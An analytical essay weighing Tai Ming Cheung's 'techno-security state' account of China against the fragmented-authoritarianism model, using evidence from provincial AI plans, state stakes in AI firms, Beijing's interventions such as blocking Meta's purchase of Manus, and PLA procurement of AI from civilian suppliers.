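# Objections to Tai Ming Cheung's account of China as a techno-security state, applied to AI

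## Cheung's techno-security state and the rival picture of a fragmented one

A "techno-security state" is a government that uses technological innovation to serve national security. Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of China's defence economy at the University of California San Diego, developed the concept in *Innovate to Dominate*, a 2022 book about China under Xi Jinping.

Artificial intelligence is a natural test of the idea. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which aims to make the country the leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Bartley (2025) notes in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that the plan also called for civil-military integration in AI, meaning that defence and commercial industry would share technology, facilities, people and money. If China works the way Cheung's term suggests,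 progress at a Chinese AI company soon benefits the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. Many China scholars doubt that the state works that way. In their account, ministries, provinces and companies bargain over large policies, and the policy that is carried out may differ greatly from the one the leadership set.

### The definition and the case for it

*The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State*, a short chapter drawn from Cheung's book, defines a techno-security state as an innovation-centred regime that seeks to maximise security. Such a state puts building technological, defence and national security capabilities first, because its leaders believe that threats are growing and because domestic coalitions that favour security strongly influence policy. Since the definition concerns priorities, a government could meet it and still be clumsy, divided or bad at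 making chips.

Cheung's case that Xi's China is a techno-security state starts with what Xi believes. No single shock pushed the country towards security in the early 2010s, and the realists then in charge of security policy thought China's situation was complicated but manageable. Xi thought they were missing the main danger. The collapse of the Soviet Union haunted him, and he believed the worst threats lay in China's domestic politics rather than on its borders. The party had put economic development first from Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao, but Xi gave security equal or higher priority. He also took personal command of the key institutions, and China lifted the limits on his tenure in 2018, so Cheung expects officials to take Xi's favoured strategies seriously for a long time.

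The chapter lists four lines of effort. Xi is building a national security state that joins domestic and external security and controls information. He has adopted an innovation-driven development strategy, which ties economic growth to military and security goals. He wants the PLA to be a top-tier global force by the mid-2030s. He has also pursued military-civil fusion, a policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, intended mainly to benefit the military. *Inside China’s Techno-Security State*, a policy brief (Cheung 2022), adds a fifth line, economic securitisation, which means shielding key industries, supply chains and strategic resources from foreign disruption. Cheung explains that the leadership added it in the late 2010s as American pressure grew, after the May 2018 sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese technology champion, had alerted it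 to the danger. The chapter's list therefore describes the original programme, before the trade conflict began.

Cheung (2025) offers more evidence in *Back to the Future*. He counts four officials with close ties to the defence industry on the Politburo chosen in 2022, the industry's largest representation ever, and six provincial party secretaries and one governor with the same background. Planners moved key parts of the PLA's modernisation forward from 2035 to 2027. The navy grew from 131 major warships and submarines in 2010 to 211 in 2020, and the nuclear arsenal grew from about 180 warheads when Xi took power to more than 600 in 2024. None of these numbers concerns AI, but they make it hard to dismiss Xi's talk of security as rhetoric.

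### How the system is meant to work

Three processes carry the load in Cheung's account: selective authoritarian mobilisation, the absorption of foreign technology, and fusion.

Selective authoritarian mobilisation means that the state concentrates money, people and authority on a few priority technologies. In *Book Talk*, a podcast interview, Cheung (2022) says that leaders pick a small number of programmes and manage them from the very top, sometimes through the Politburo Standing Committee or Xi himself. They then bring in the best people and institutions from across the country, in a way that he thinks a less state-led system cannot match. The model case is the nuclear weapons and missile programme that began in the 1950s. The approach's weaknesses come from the same features: officials often pick the wrong winners, there is little competition or transparency, and the approach works badly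 when money is short.

For decades, much of the technology that China mobilised came from abroad. China follows a formula of "introduce, digest, assimilate and re-innovate", which means it acquires a foreign technology, legally or otherwise, learns how it works, absorbs it into domestic industry and builds its own version. Cheung thinks China did this very well. He also reports that the Chinese authorities no longer think it is enough, because copying will never take China to the technological frontier. Military-civil fusion is supposed to join the civilian and defence economies so that commercial advances reach weapons designers and both sides draw on a common base of research.

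Bitzinger's (2023) scholarly review of Cheung's book, also titled *Innovate to Dominate*, notes that mobilisation and absorption are not unique to China. The Manhattan Project was selective mobilisation. Japan rebuilt its arms industry after the war by acquiring foreign technology and spreading it through the national industrial base, and South Korea did something similar with cars and ships. This is a fair warning against treating the methods themselves as signs of a uniquely Chinese threat. It is a weaker objection to Cheung, because he also applies the idea of a techno-security state to the United States and Russia.

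Bitzinger's remark about selectivity is a more serious objection. Bitzinger credits Cheung with finding that mobilisation under Xi has spread from a few projects to many, and adds that "everything is a priority". That expansion is hard to reconcile with the 2022 interview, in which the model still works because the state picks a small number of programmes. China's five-year plan for 2021–25 named AI, semiconductors, quantum information, neuroscience, biotechnology, deep space and the deep sea among its critical fields. Mobilising for all of these at once is different from building a bomb, so the bomb programme is a poor guide to how well the state will do.

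### Military-civil fusion as a policy

Military-civil fusion predates Xi. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, traces efforts to restructure military-civilian relations to serve development back to the early reform era, and finds that the slogan and many of the individual measures were already in use under Hu Jintao. But Hu's government never managed to create a body to coordinate the civilian authorities and the military. Cheung writes that fusion was a mid-level priority in those years and competed with others for attention.

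Xi made military-civil fusion a national priority in 2015. In July 2016 the party centre issued an "Opinion" that treated fusion as a new strategy for governing the relationship between the economy and defence. In January 2017 it set up the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, with Xi as chair. The leadership approved a strategy outline in March 2018, which was still unpublished when Cheung wrote about it in 2022.

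By then the term had almost disappeared from public view. Foreign governments had come to see fusion as a threat, and the Chinese authorities began censoring the word in 2019, as Cheung reported in *National Strategic Integration* (2023). In the same work he describes the policy as "shelved" by the end of the decade, though in September 2022 he had expected fusion to keep its standing for as long as Xi ruled. In his view, its substance passed to a larger successor that he calls National Strategic Integration, which is meant to pool resources across civil and military, central and provincial, and state and private bodies. The fusion commission also oversees this successor.

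The evidence for the successor is thin. Cheung searched five official outlets and found an average of fewer than 20 mentions a year from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had spoken about it to military delegates. No major policy document had appeared. This silence could mean that the idea had gained no traction or that Beijing was hiding it, and Cheung strongly favours the second explanation. That is plausible, given what happened to fusion, but nobody can tell from the absence of documents whether a programme is hidden or stalled. In 2025, Cheung still described the successor as opaque and in its infancy.

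### What Cheung concedes

Cheung himself acknowledges much of what critics hold against his account of the techno-security state. He calls the separation of the civilian and defence sectors long-standing and deeply entrenched, and in 2023 he still described the two as operating on separate tracks. The China Project's *China is the U.S.’s techno-security bogeyman*, a magazine review that quotes freely from the book, attributes the separation partly to people typically spending their whole careers inside a single bureaucratic system, and to China having done little to train staff who could work across the divide. The reviewer reports that Cheung finds the results modest and thinks Western governments exaggerate them. Cheung also warns that "a fragmented techno-security state will be severely handicapped" against its rivals, using the same adjective as his critics.

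Cheung also tries not to exaggerate the size of the techno-security state. He measures it by the "techno-security burden", the share of the economy that goes to organisations with primary or secondary national security roles. He puts this at 5–6 per cent of GDP for China and 6–7 per cent for the United States. The China Project cites lower figures from the book, 3.5 per cent for China and about 6 per cent for the United States, perhaps because they cover only the core organisations. The American burden is heavier in both sets of figures. In the 2022 interview, Cheung warned against portraying China as a "techno-security monster", since more than 90 per cent of its economy does ordinary commercial business.

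Private companies have a larger place in the framework than its name suggests. Cheung warns that the abrupt crackdowns on big technology companies and the long pandemic lockdown could disrupt China's move to self-reliance. He also describes a plan, within the innovation-driven strategy, to replace rigid top-down management with a pluralistic, decentralised and "enterprise-focused" system. The state would keep strategic planning, major strategic tasks and support for basic research. This plan is an official intention from the middle of the last decade and, like official promises of coordination, proves little about practice. Still, because Cheung's account includes it, the existence of enterprising private AI firms is not evidence against him.

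Cheung writes little about AI itself. In 2022 he thought China was advancing, though more in its ability to use information than in the technology. In 2023 he listed AI among the fields in which the state planned national laboratories. He goes further in a 2025 brief, writing that Chinese leaders now distinguish the traditional defence industry from a new one for emerging technologies, and that in 2024 Xi called for major "intelligentised" projects, a term that covers AI, advanced robotics and automation. Cheung thinks that shipbuilders and missile makers can handle the maritime and space parts of this agenda, while AI and cyber will require "truly new industrial capabilities". The established arms makers therefore cannot yet meet the state's demand in those two fields. Other writers have since made AI more central. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) treats it as a pivotal frontier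 in a shift to "techno-security statecraft".

Bitzinger doubts that the system suits AI, because Xi's tight personal control could discourage technological risk-taking. He made this forecast in early 2023 and did not base it on a case study of AI. Cheung shares the worry about Xi and thinks Xi's power has turned the leadership into something like an echo chamber.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

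Brødsgaard dates the rival model to a 1988 study by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Lieberthal explained its logic and limits in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*. Before the reforms of the late 1970s, some scholars explained Chinese policy by the preferences of its leaders, while others saw a "cellular" country whose localities could weaken directives from above. The reforms gave foreign scholars unprecedented access to Chinese officials, especially in the economic ministries, and what they saw fitted neither account. Lieberthal looked at the bureaucracy between the leaders and the localities, and argued that authority below the very peak was "fragmented and disjointed".

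When Beijing wants a large investment project, it needs the agreement of several bodies with no common superior below the top leadership, because a ministry and a province hold the same rank and neither can command the other. Local governments also have funds outside the central budget, which they can spend as they choose. Each unit gathers information that favours its version of the project, and argues hard for it because leaders have largely stopped purging people for backing the wrong proposal. The result is bargaining, which Lieberthal defines as negotiation over resources between units that can in effect veto one another. Vague orders are the least effective. Melanie Manion, who studied the retirement of officials for the same volume, found that middle-ranking bureaucrats treated an ambivalent policy as no policy at all. Leaders know this and often try to win provincial officials' support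 instead of coercing them.

Lieberthal acknowledged that the research behind the model mainly covered the economic cluster, one of six in the Chinese bureaucracy. Contributors who studied education, personnel and the military found far less bargaining, and he described the PLA as "virtually a separate state". Bargaining is more likely where tangible resources are at stake, where both sides need each other and where the rules are unclear. No institution could stop the top leaders from redrawing the whole system if they agreed strongly enough or if one of them emerged as a new strongman.

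Xi looks much like that strongman, and he chairs the commission that is supposed to join the economy to the army. Lieberthal's text therefore does not settle what to expect of fusion. His contributors found the least bargaining in the areas that cover fusion's military side and the most in those that cover its civilian side, which involves local money, industrial parks and company contracts.

Lim applied the model to this case. The 2017 commission was a real innovation, and provinces copied it. But a dozen state-owned conglomerates controlled arms production from research to procurement, and the planning commission, the military and the agency that supervises state companies appeared to want different things from reform of the conglomerates. Lim declined to give a verdict so early. Lim cites a 2020 report by Cheung and Eric Hagt for these divided preferences, so Cheung himself co-wrote part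 of the evidence for fragmentation within fusion that is meant to challenge his framework.

Later scholars widened the model. Andrew Mertha's "2.0" version of 2009 added the media and non-governmental organisations, and Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri extended the argument to foreign relations in their book *Fractured China*. The Diplomat (2023) made the case more bluntly: Xi depends on the bureaucracy to carry out policy, so he cannot escape its divisions, and analysts who infer China's strategy from central documents mistake the state for a unitary actor. Some of this criticism applies to Cheung, because his briefs rely heavily on speeches, plans and official media, which are good evidence of what leaders want but weak evidence of whether anyone complied. He told UC San Diego's news service, in *Innovate to Dominate*, that he wanted to connect disparate strands into "a coherent, integrated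 whole", so some of the coherence he describes may come from his framework rather than from China.

The opposite criticism is that the fragmented model is outdated. *China’s Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping*, a review essay, describes Xi's goal as a "fused authoritarianism" that draws on the Mao period. Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick go further in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*, a summary of their journal article on foreign policy. They call the system "flexible authoritarianism", in which the centre sets broad goals and leaves ministries, state-owned enterprises, the military and nominally private companies free to pursue them within unwritten "bounds of the permissible". Nearly all the important actors are party members or hold party posts, and those who overstep the bounds lose their jobs. When CEFC, a private company meant to promote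 Chinese interests in the Czech Republic, became embroiled in a corruption scandal and failed to finance the investments it had agreed, Beijing replaced it with a state-owned enterprise.

This is a useful correction, because local freedom and central direction can coexist. But almost any record fits the model, because Taylor and Garlick hold that apparent inconsistencies are often deliberate, meant to disorientate rivals. Even the CEFC case can be read as an agent going astray until somebody noticed. Another weakness is that their evidence comes from foreign policy rather than AI. Bartley applies the argument to AI and settles on a hybrid, in which local latitude survives where growth and market incentives dominate, while the party asserts vertical control over technologies it considers strategically vital, and has done so more firmly since 2022.

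### Intent, coordination and performance

Participants in the debate tend to conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that China's leaders want to put security first, that the many parts of the system act together on that priority, and that the effort produces results.

Cheung makes the claim about intent with little hedging, and speeches, institutions and appointments are good evidence for it. Those who see the state as fragmented don't need to deny it, because their model concerns what happens to an order after leaders give it.

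Cheung is much less consistent about coordination. He mostly describes it as an aim, writing that fusion "seeks to" integrate and that the challenge is "daunting". His boldest statement came in 2023, when he wrote that building a system to lead, manage and implement National Strategic Integration "appears to have been largely accomplished". The party had created a second commission, for science and technology, to work alongside the one for fusion, but creating a commission does not ensure that ministries and provinces will obey it.

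Cheung's judgement of performance varies by field. He is confident about warships, missiles and warheads, where he sees much of the defence industry working at a wartime pace. He is guarded about fusion and says little about AI beyond calling it one of several "pockets of excellence". Evidence that provinces duplicate one another's AI projects, or that AI companies chase profit, therefore bears on coordination, about which he has claimed least. It would count heavily against interpreting "techno-security state" to mean that the coordination already exists.

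## Who steers Chinese AI: Beijing, local governments or private firms

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the push for AI came mostly from provinces and companies. They wanted growth and subsidies, gave little thought to geopolitics, and were promoting AI before the central government made it a national cause. Many Western accounts instead treat the 2017 AI plan as an order from Beijing that the rest of the country carried out. Zeng was answering commentators on the "AI race" rather than Cheung, but if Zeng is right, economic rivalry inside China did more than national security to produce the country's AI boom.

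### The argument from local plans

In 2015 and 2016, 14 provincial-level governments issued 20 AI plans. All 14 issued more after the national plan came out in July 2017. Zeng thinks many of the later plans were old ones with a new label, which let the provinces collect central support for things they were already doing.

The provinces' targets also look uncoordinated. The national plan called for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Eleven provinces' targets added up to 344 billion yuan, and those of Shanghai and Sichuan alone were enough to meet the national goal. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual size at 57 billion yuan in 2019. Provinces offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and grants to the same limited pool of companies and engineers, while four central agencies fought over who would run AI policy.

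This is good evidence against central coordination, but weaker evidence about motive. The early dates show that Beijing did not invent AI policy, but it could still have taken up a local growth programme in 2017 for strategic reasons of its own. Zeng partly accepts this, quoting Xi's description of AI as a "strategic handhold" in global technology competition and conceding that such thinking shaped the plan. Zeng still ranks growth first, partly because the plan's numerical goals are for industrial output, but output is much easier to quantify than security. The count of early plans may also be too high. Zeng's example from Guangdong, dated February 2016, is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing", and Zeng complains in the same article that people in China use the term AI loosely.

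### The 2017 plan in the provinces

*Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) compares the language and goals of 580 AI policy documents that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022 with the central government's. The national plan mentions international competition and similar terms 14 times, defence 11 times and national security 8 times. The provinces' new AI policies together mention them 11, 14 and 4 times. Shanghai, Jiangsu and the city government of Beijing never use these terms. Anhui worried about competition, but with other provinces that had published AI plans first. The references to defence came mainly from places with large military industries, such as Shaanxi, Jilin and Sichuan.

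A province has no army or foreign policy, so it would have little reason to discuss either even in a well-coordinated state. Beijing could set the strategic aim and leave the provinces to build the industry. The gap on basic research is more telling, because Beijing's strategy needed that research. The national plan identified basic theory and core algorithms as China's weak points and made breakthroughs in them a priority. The provinces wrote far more about services, applications and businesses, and those that did mention basic research usually meant applied or cutting-edge work.

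Local governments also responded at very different speeds. Jiangxi published its plan about six weeks after the national one, while the city of Beijing, the country's leading AI centre, took until May 2023. Seven provinces and regions still had no plan by then. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some of the quickest provinces copied the national text to show loyalty, while richer ones took longer because they were adapting it to their own needs. If so, publishing a plan quickly is weak evidence of real coordination.

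Guangxi, a poor region bordering Vietnam, shows what a local government could do with the plan. It had few AI companies and weak universities, yet it published its own plan in 251 days and issued 20 AI policies by 2022, compared with 13 from the city of Beijing. Chen Wu, then the region's chairman, saw AI as a way to increase trade with Southeast Asia. Guangxi paid companies to do AI research, set up an innovation hub with Huawei, and in 2019 held the first of a series of AI summits between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Its 2020 target for the core AI industry was only 3 billion yuan.

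Khanal and colleagues see this as a disadvantaged region using AI to gain economic and political capital. That seems right, but Guangxi's scheme also served Beijing's foreign-policy goal of closer digital links with neighbouring countries. Zeng also moved closer to this mixed picture in a later article, which Khanal and colleagues cite, describing the 2017 plan as an attempt to securitise AI, or treat it as a matter of national security.

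### Private companies and their owners

Most engineers who build Chinese AI work outside central and provincial government. China's usual industrial policy favours self-sufficiency, two or three national champions and a strong military role. Ding (2023), in *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development*, argues that the AI sector departs from this policy because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. In Ding's account, its benefits come when many industries adopt it, which requires open flows of information and mainly civilian development.

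Ding points to three adaptations. The five-year plan for 2021–25 was the first to endorse open-source software. The science ministry named four companies to an AI "national team" in 2017, then let others apply, and the team had grown to fifteen by 2019. And commercial companies, rather than the military, incubated the technology, although the military buys from some of them. Some older practices persist. The industry ministry promoted Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the code-sharing site GitHub, but developers largely preferred GitHub. In computer vision, over 70 per cent of practitioners reported using PyTorch, a framework that Facebook originally developed, and only 6.5 per cent used any Chinese framework.

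The state does own parts of some of these companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), found that state shareholders held an average of 6.17 per cent of the fifteen national champions. Ten of the fifteen had no state equity at all, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, had a state stake of 41.6 per cent, almost half of the sum of all fifteen stakes.

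Cheng and Lim argue that the state as investor gains influence in other ways. The state-owned operator China Mobile held about 12 per cent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek by 2021 and nominates a director to the committee that advises on iFlytek's strategy and research. A fund under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Such "golden shares" are often only 1 per cent of the equity but can carry a veto over major decisions. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have also held seats in national political bodies, though these seats may protect founders from the party as much as they give it control of their companies.

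According to Cheng and Lim, the state relies heavily on inducements when it regulates AI companies, with local governments offering subsidies and tax relief to those that follow national priorities and enforcing some rules lightly. When the state buys from these companies, it restricts what they may do with government data, so many train their products on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. This weakens the popular idea that Chinese AI companies can freely use government data.

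The study describes formal arrangements better than it describes who holds power. Its list of champions dates from 2017 to 2019, so it includes a tutoring company and leaves out DeepSeek. Low state ownership also did little to protect Alibaba during the technology crackdown of 2020–22, when the authorities suspended the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) attribute the crackdown to the party's wish for political and ideological control. Such control could count as security, since Cheung says Xi believes the worst threats are domestic. But if security covers even antitrust fines, the claim that China is a techno-security state becomes very hard to refute.

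DeepSeek, whose R1 model reached the global frontier in early 2025, shows how quickly ownership can change. It started in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). It took no outside funding until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion and Tencent about 10 billion, while a national AI fund contributed less than 1 billion. A second round in October raised 105.5 billion. Citing The Information, the technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) that state investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied 27 per cent of the second round, up from 2 per cent of the first.

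So far this money has not given the investors formal control. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, an article on a Hangzhou news site, reports that the second-round investors hold 17.265 per cent of the company through a partnership that gives them no votes. The first round had the same structure, except that the national AI fund stayed outside the partnership. This suggests that the state wanted a different position from the other investors, even for a small sum.

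Competition for customers explains much of what these companies do. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download, including American rivals, which helps them win users and developers but makes it hard to keep a strategic technology secret. Tencent develops its own models yet has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek, which makes sense as a commercial hedge. According to 智东西, DeepSeek doubled the size of its second round because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted protection against an AI bubble. Openness can also serve the state's plans, because free models, as Singer and Sheehan note, let provinces build their own applications without the high cost of training a frontier system.

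### Chips and models

In Bartley's hybrid account, this freedom has limits, which have tightened since about 2022, especially where China has lost access to foreign supply. Chips are the central example. China aimed to meet 70 per cent of its semiconductor needs itself by 2025, but by 2024 it had reached an estimated 30 per cent and was $1 trillion short of the investment it needed. Bartley argues that local governments had pursued the economic promise of AI at the expense of Beijing's security aims, and that American export bans then convinced central planners that subsidies alone would not close the gap.

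The logic is persuasive, and any account of Chinese AI that leaves out chips is incomplete. The evidence for tighter coordination is weaker. Bartley relies on a data-centre plan for 2021–23 and 2022 guidance on applying AI, but neither shows that the promised coordination happened. Bartley also reports that in July 2025 Xi publicly criticised "reckless investment" by local governments in strategic industries, and the duplication and waste it caused. This shows that Xi wanted control, but also that the provinces were still doing much of what Zeng had described three years into the supposed tightening.

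Singer and Sheehan describe nearly the opposite trend for models over the same years. They think Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels weak. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Beijing felt weak both technologically and economically. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed rules that would have required all training data and outputs of generative AI to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected publicly and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, was considerably softer, and Beijing also delayed its plans for a comprehensive AI law. The two accounts are compatible if the tightening that Bartley sees was mostly in hardware, while companies that built models got more freedom.

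The results also differ between models and chips. Chinese models matched the best American ones in early 2025 and were some months behind in late 2026. China was less than halfway to its 2025 chip target a year before the deadline. A shortage of high-end chips may also have held back the models. Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that it might be delaying R2, DeepSeek's planned successor to R1.

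The comparison between chips and models supports Bartley's point that Beijing's control varies between layers of the same industry. It does not show that China does well where the market leads and badly where the state does. Advanced chips depend on manufacturing equipment that foreign governments will not let China buy, whereas model developers could learn from published research and train on Nvidia chips that they had stockpiled or that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the export rules. The state also intervenes most where the problem is hardest.

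Official plans reflect this difference. The party's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–30, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other core technologies. For AI, they include basic research and more computing power, but they put great weight on using it across industry, public services and government, which is the purpose of the "AI Plus" campaign. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan thought the campaign was still a rallying cry that gave ministries no specific duties. The State Council issued a formal policy the following month, with a goal of more than 70 per cent uptake for AI devices and agents by 2027. Adoption targets like this one are mainly about productivity, though a leadership worried about American pressure may see productivity as a source of security.

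### When Beijing overrules a company

Some of the clearest evidence for Cheung's account comes from cases in which the authorities stopped companies from pursuing an obvious commercial interest. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

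DeepSeek's success led to restrictions on its employees. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets, and that the authorities told headhunters not to approach the company. Officials also advised China's leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened the company's potential investors. A provincial government will evidently enforce national security when a company is important enough, even though provincial policy papers may rarely mention it.

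The most public case is Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese roots. Meta bought it for about $2 billion, but on 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* describes the order as a one-line statement. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis by a Beijing lawyer, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under investment rules that date from 2021.

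After Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, private investors negotiated over who would own the company. Li (2026) reports in *Tencent seeks control of Manus after China blocks Meta's US$2 billion AI* that by July Tencent was in talks to lead a buyback and become the largest shareholder. In August, Manus said it would resume independent operations, as CNA reported in *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

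These interventions are all prohibitions. They show that the state can and will stop an AI company from buying a chip, selling itself or sending its staff abroad, even when this hurts the company. They are much weaker evidence that officials decide what the company builds. A government could use such vetoes to keep valuable technology at home while leaving research and products almost entirely to the market.

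Local governments still treat national campaigns as opportunities. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, responded to AI Plus with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, built around Shenyang's factories and Dalian's technology companies. Singer and Sheehan compare the rush of provinces and state-owned enterprises to adopt DeepSeek's models in 2025 with the scramble that followed the 2017 plan. Many of these local governments were deep in debt and were again spending on AI partly to attract investment and impress their superiors.

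## Whether military-civil fusion brings civilian AI to the army

Beijing can stop an AI company from selling itself to Meta, but blocking the sale does not give the army the company's technology. The PLA still has to find out what civilian companies can do, buy or copy their technology, and make it work on a drone or in a headquarters. Military-civil fusion is supposed to make this easier. Broad comparisons with the United States suggest it has achieved little, but the PLA's purchasing records list hundreds of AI suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry.

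### Ding's comparison with the United States

Ding, who had argued that China's AI sector departs from the country's usual industrial policy, published a measure of civil-military integration in April 2025. It covers four channels through which civilian and defence organisations can help each other: research, technology and know-how, infrastructure, and finance. Ding scores each country from 1 to 4 on every channel and averages the scores. The American score is nearly three times China's, even though China has a national fusion strategy and a commission under Xi to run it.

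The United States leads on all the main indicators. An American defence patent cites about 9.3 civilian patents, and a Chinese one about 2.9. Nearly 60,000 private firms belong to the American defence supply base, compared with about 22,000 in China's. About 90 per cent of contracting is competitive in the United States, compared with 25 per cent in China.

These gaps are wide enough to make Ding's ranking of the two countries credible, but the exact ratio is much less informative. The scale starts at 1, so no country could score more than four times as much as another, and the same judgements on a scale from 0 to 3 would produce a much bigger ratio. Some of the indicators also partly reflect other differences. American law requires patent applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, which tends to lengthen their lists of citations, and a larger defence budget can support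 more suppliers.

Ding's estimate for the finance channel depends heavily on assumptions. China's fusion funds, which combine state and private money, raised about $17.5 billion a year. Ding assumes that a quarter of this was for dual-use (civilian and military) technology, that the funds spent a quarter of that amount, and that a quarter of the spending was defence money. This leaves about $270 million a year, which Ding compares with $4 billion in the United States.

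Multiplying three guesses magnifies any error in them. If each share were a half instead of a quarter, the Chinese figure would be about $2.2 billion. The American figure is also too high for the comparison, since only half of the $4 billion is Defense Department money, while Ding's last step removes non-defence money from the Chinese total. Comparing only defence money reduces the American lead from about fifteen times to about seven. If the shares were also halves, China would be slightly ahead.

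Ding still has a good reason to keep the shares low. Cheung found that the ten largest fusion funds invested mostly in civilian business, so the fund managers seem to have used fusion as a label to attract money, much as the provinces used AI plans. Since this is Cheung's own finding, it hardly refutes him, but it is a reason not to treat the sums raised in the name of fusion as military spending.

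Two other problems limit what the measure can show about AI today. Some of the Chinese data predate the fusion drive, so they cannot show whether the policy worked. Little of the evidence concerns AI, and a country whose shipyards and aircraft factories gain little knowledge from civilian industry might still be good at buying software.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It defines AI broadly enough to include drones, virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the study concentrates on the 338 that won two or more.

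It sorts these repeat winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that do not report state ownership. The values below exclude notices without a price, which make up more than a third of the notices for research institutions and just over a fifth of those for the other two groups.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total published value | Average contract |
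|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned enterprises took more than 60 per cent of the money, and their average contract was over four times as large as a nontraditional vendor's. The biggest winner among the state-owned enterprises, the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. These figures show that the old arms conglomerates do not have AI to themselves, although new companies have not displaced them.

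How much of this is civilian technology depends on who the nontraditional vendors are. The most successful, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021 to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. The contracts included a speech-processing and translation system similar to what iFlytek sells commercially, so this looks like a real transfer of civilian AI. But iFlytek, which is part-owned by China Mobile, was already familiar to the security services, having helped to build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

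Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that started in 2016, is less of a civilian company. McFaul and colleagues present it as a model of what Beijing wants from fusion. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. But Tengden's founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state institute that designs fighter aircraft, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in the company. Tengden may have brought competition into the arms industry, but much of its expertise came from that industry.

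The companies behind China's best-known models are harder to find in these records. Only five of the repeat winners are based in Zhejiang, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Beijing has 97, and Jiangsu, Sichuan and Shaanxi, all centres of the defence industry, together have 77. Guangdong, which has little tradition of arms production, is the exception, with nontraditional vendors making up 16 of its 20 repeat winners.

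University contracts are some of the clearest evidence that civilian expertise reaches the PLA. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, and Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. An Australian tracker of Chinese universities' defence links nevertheless rates East China Normal "low risk". The projects are small, but they are applied military work at institutions that also collaborate with Western researchers.

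McFaul and colleagues also see signs of competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders and the study calculates the rates only for organisations that had won at least twice. The PLA also has little reason to publish a tender for work it has already promised to one supplier. The market for small AI contracts could therefore be open and fairly competitive even if most procurement is not, as Ding's figure implies. McFaul and colleagues say that state-owned enterprises remain shielded from competition, especially for major weapons.

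The market is small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's military spending are several hundred billion dollars a year. Classified contracts would add an unknown amount and could favour either kind of supplier. Ownership is also uncertain, because the study relies on what companies say about themselves, and many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

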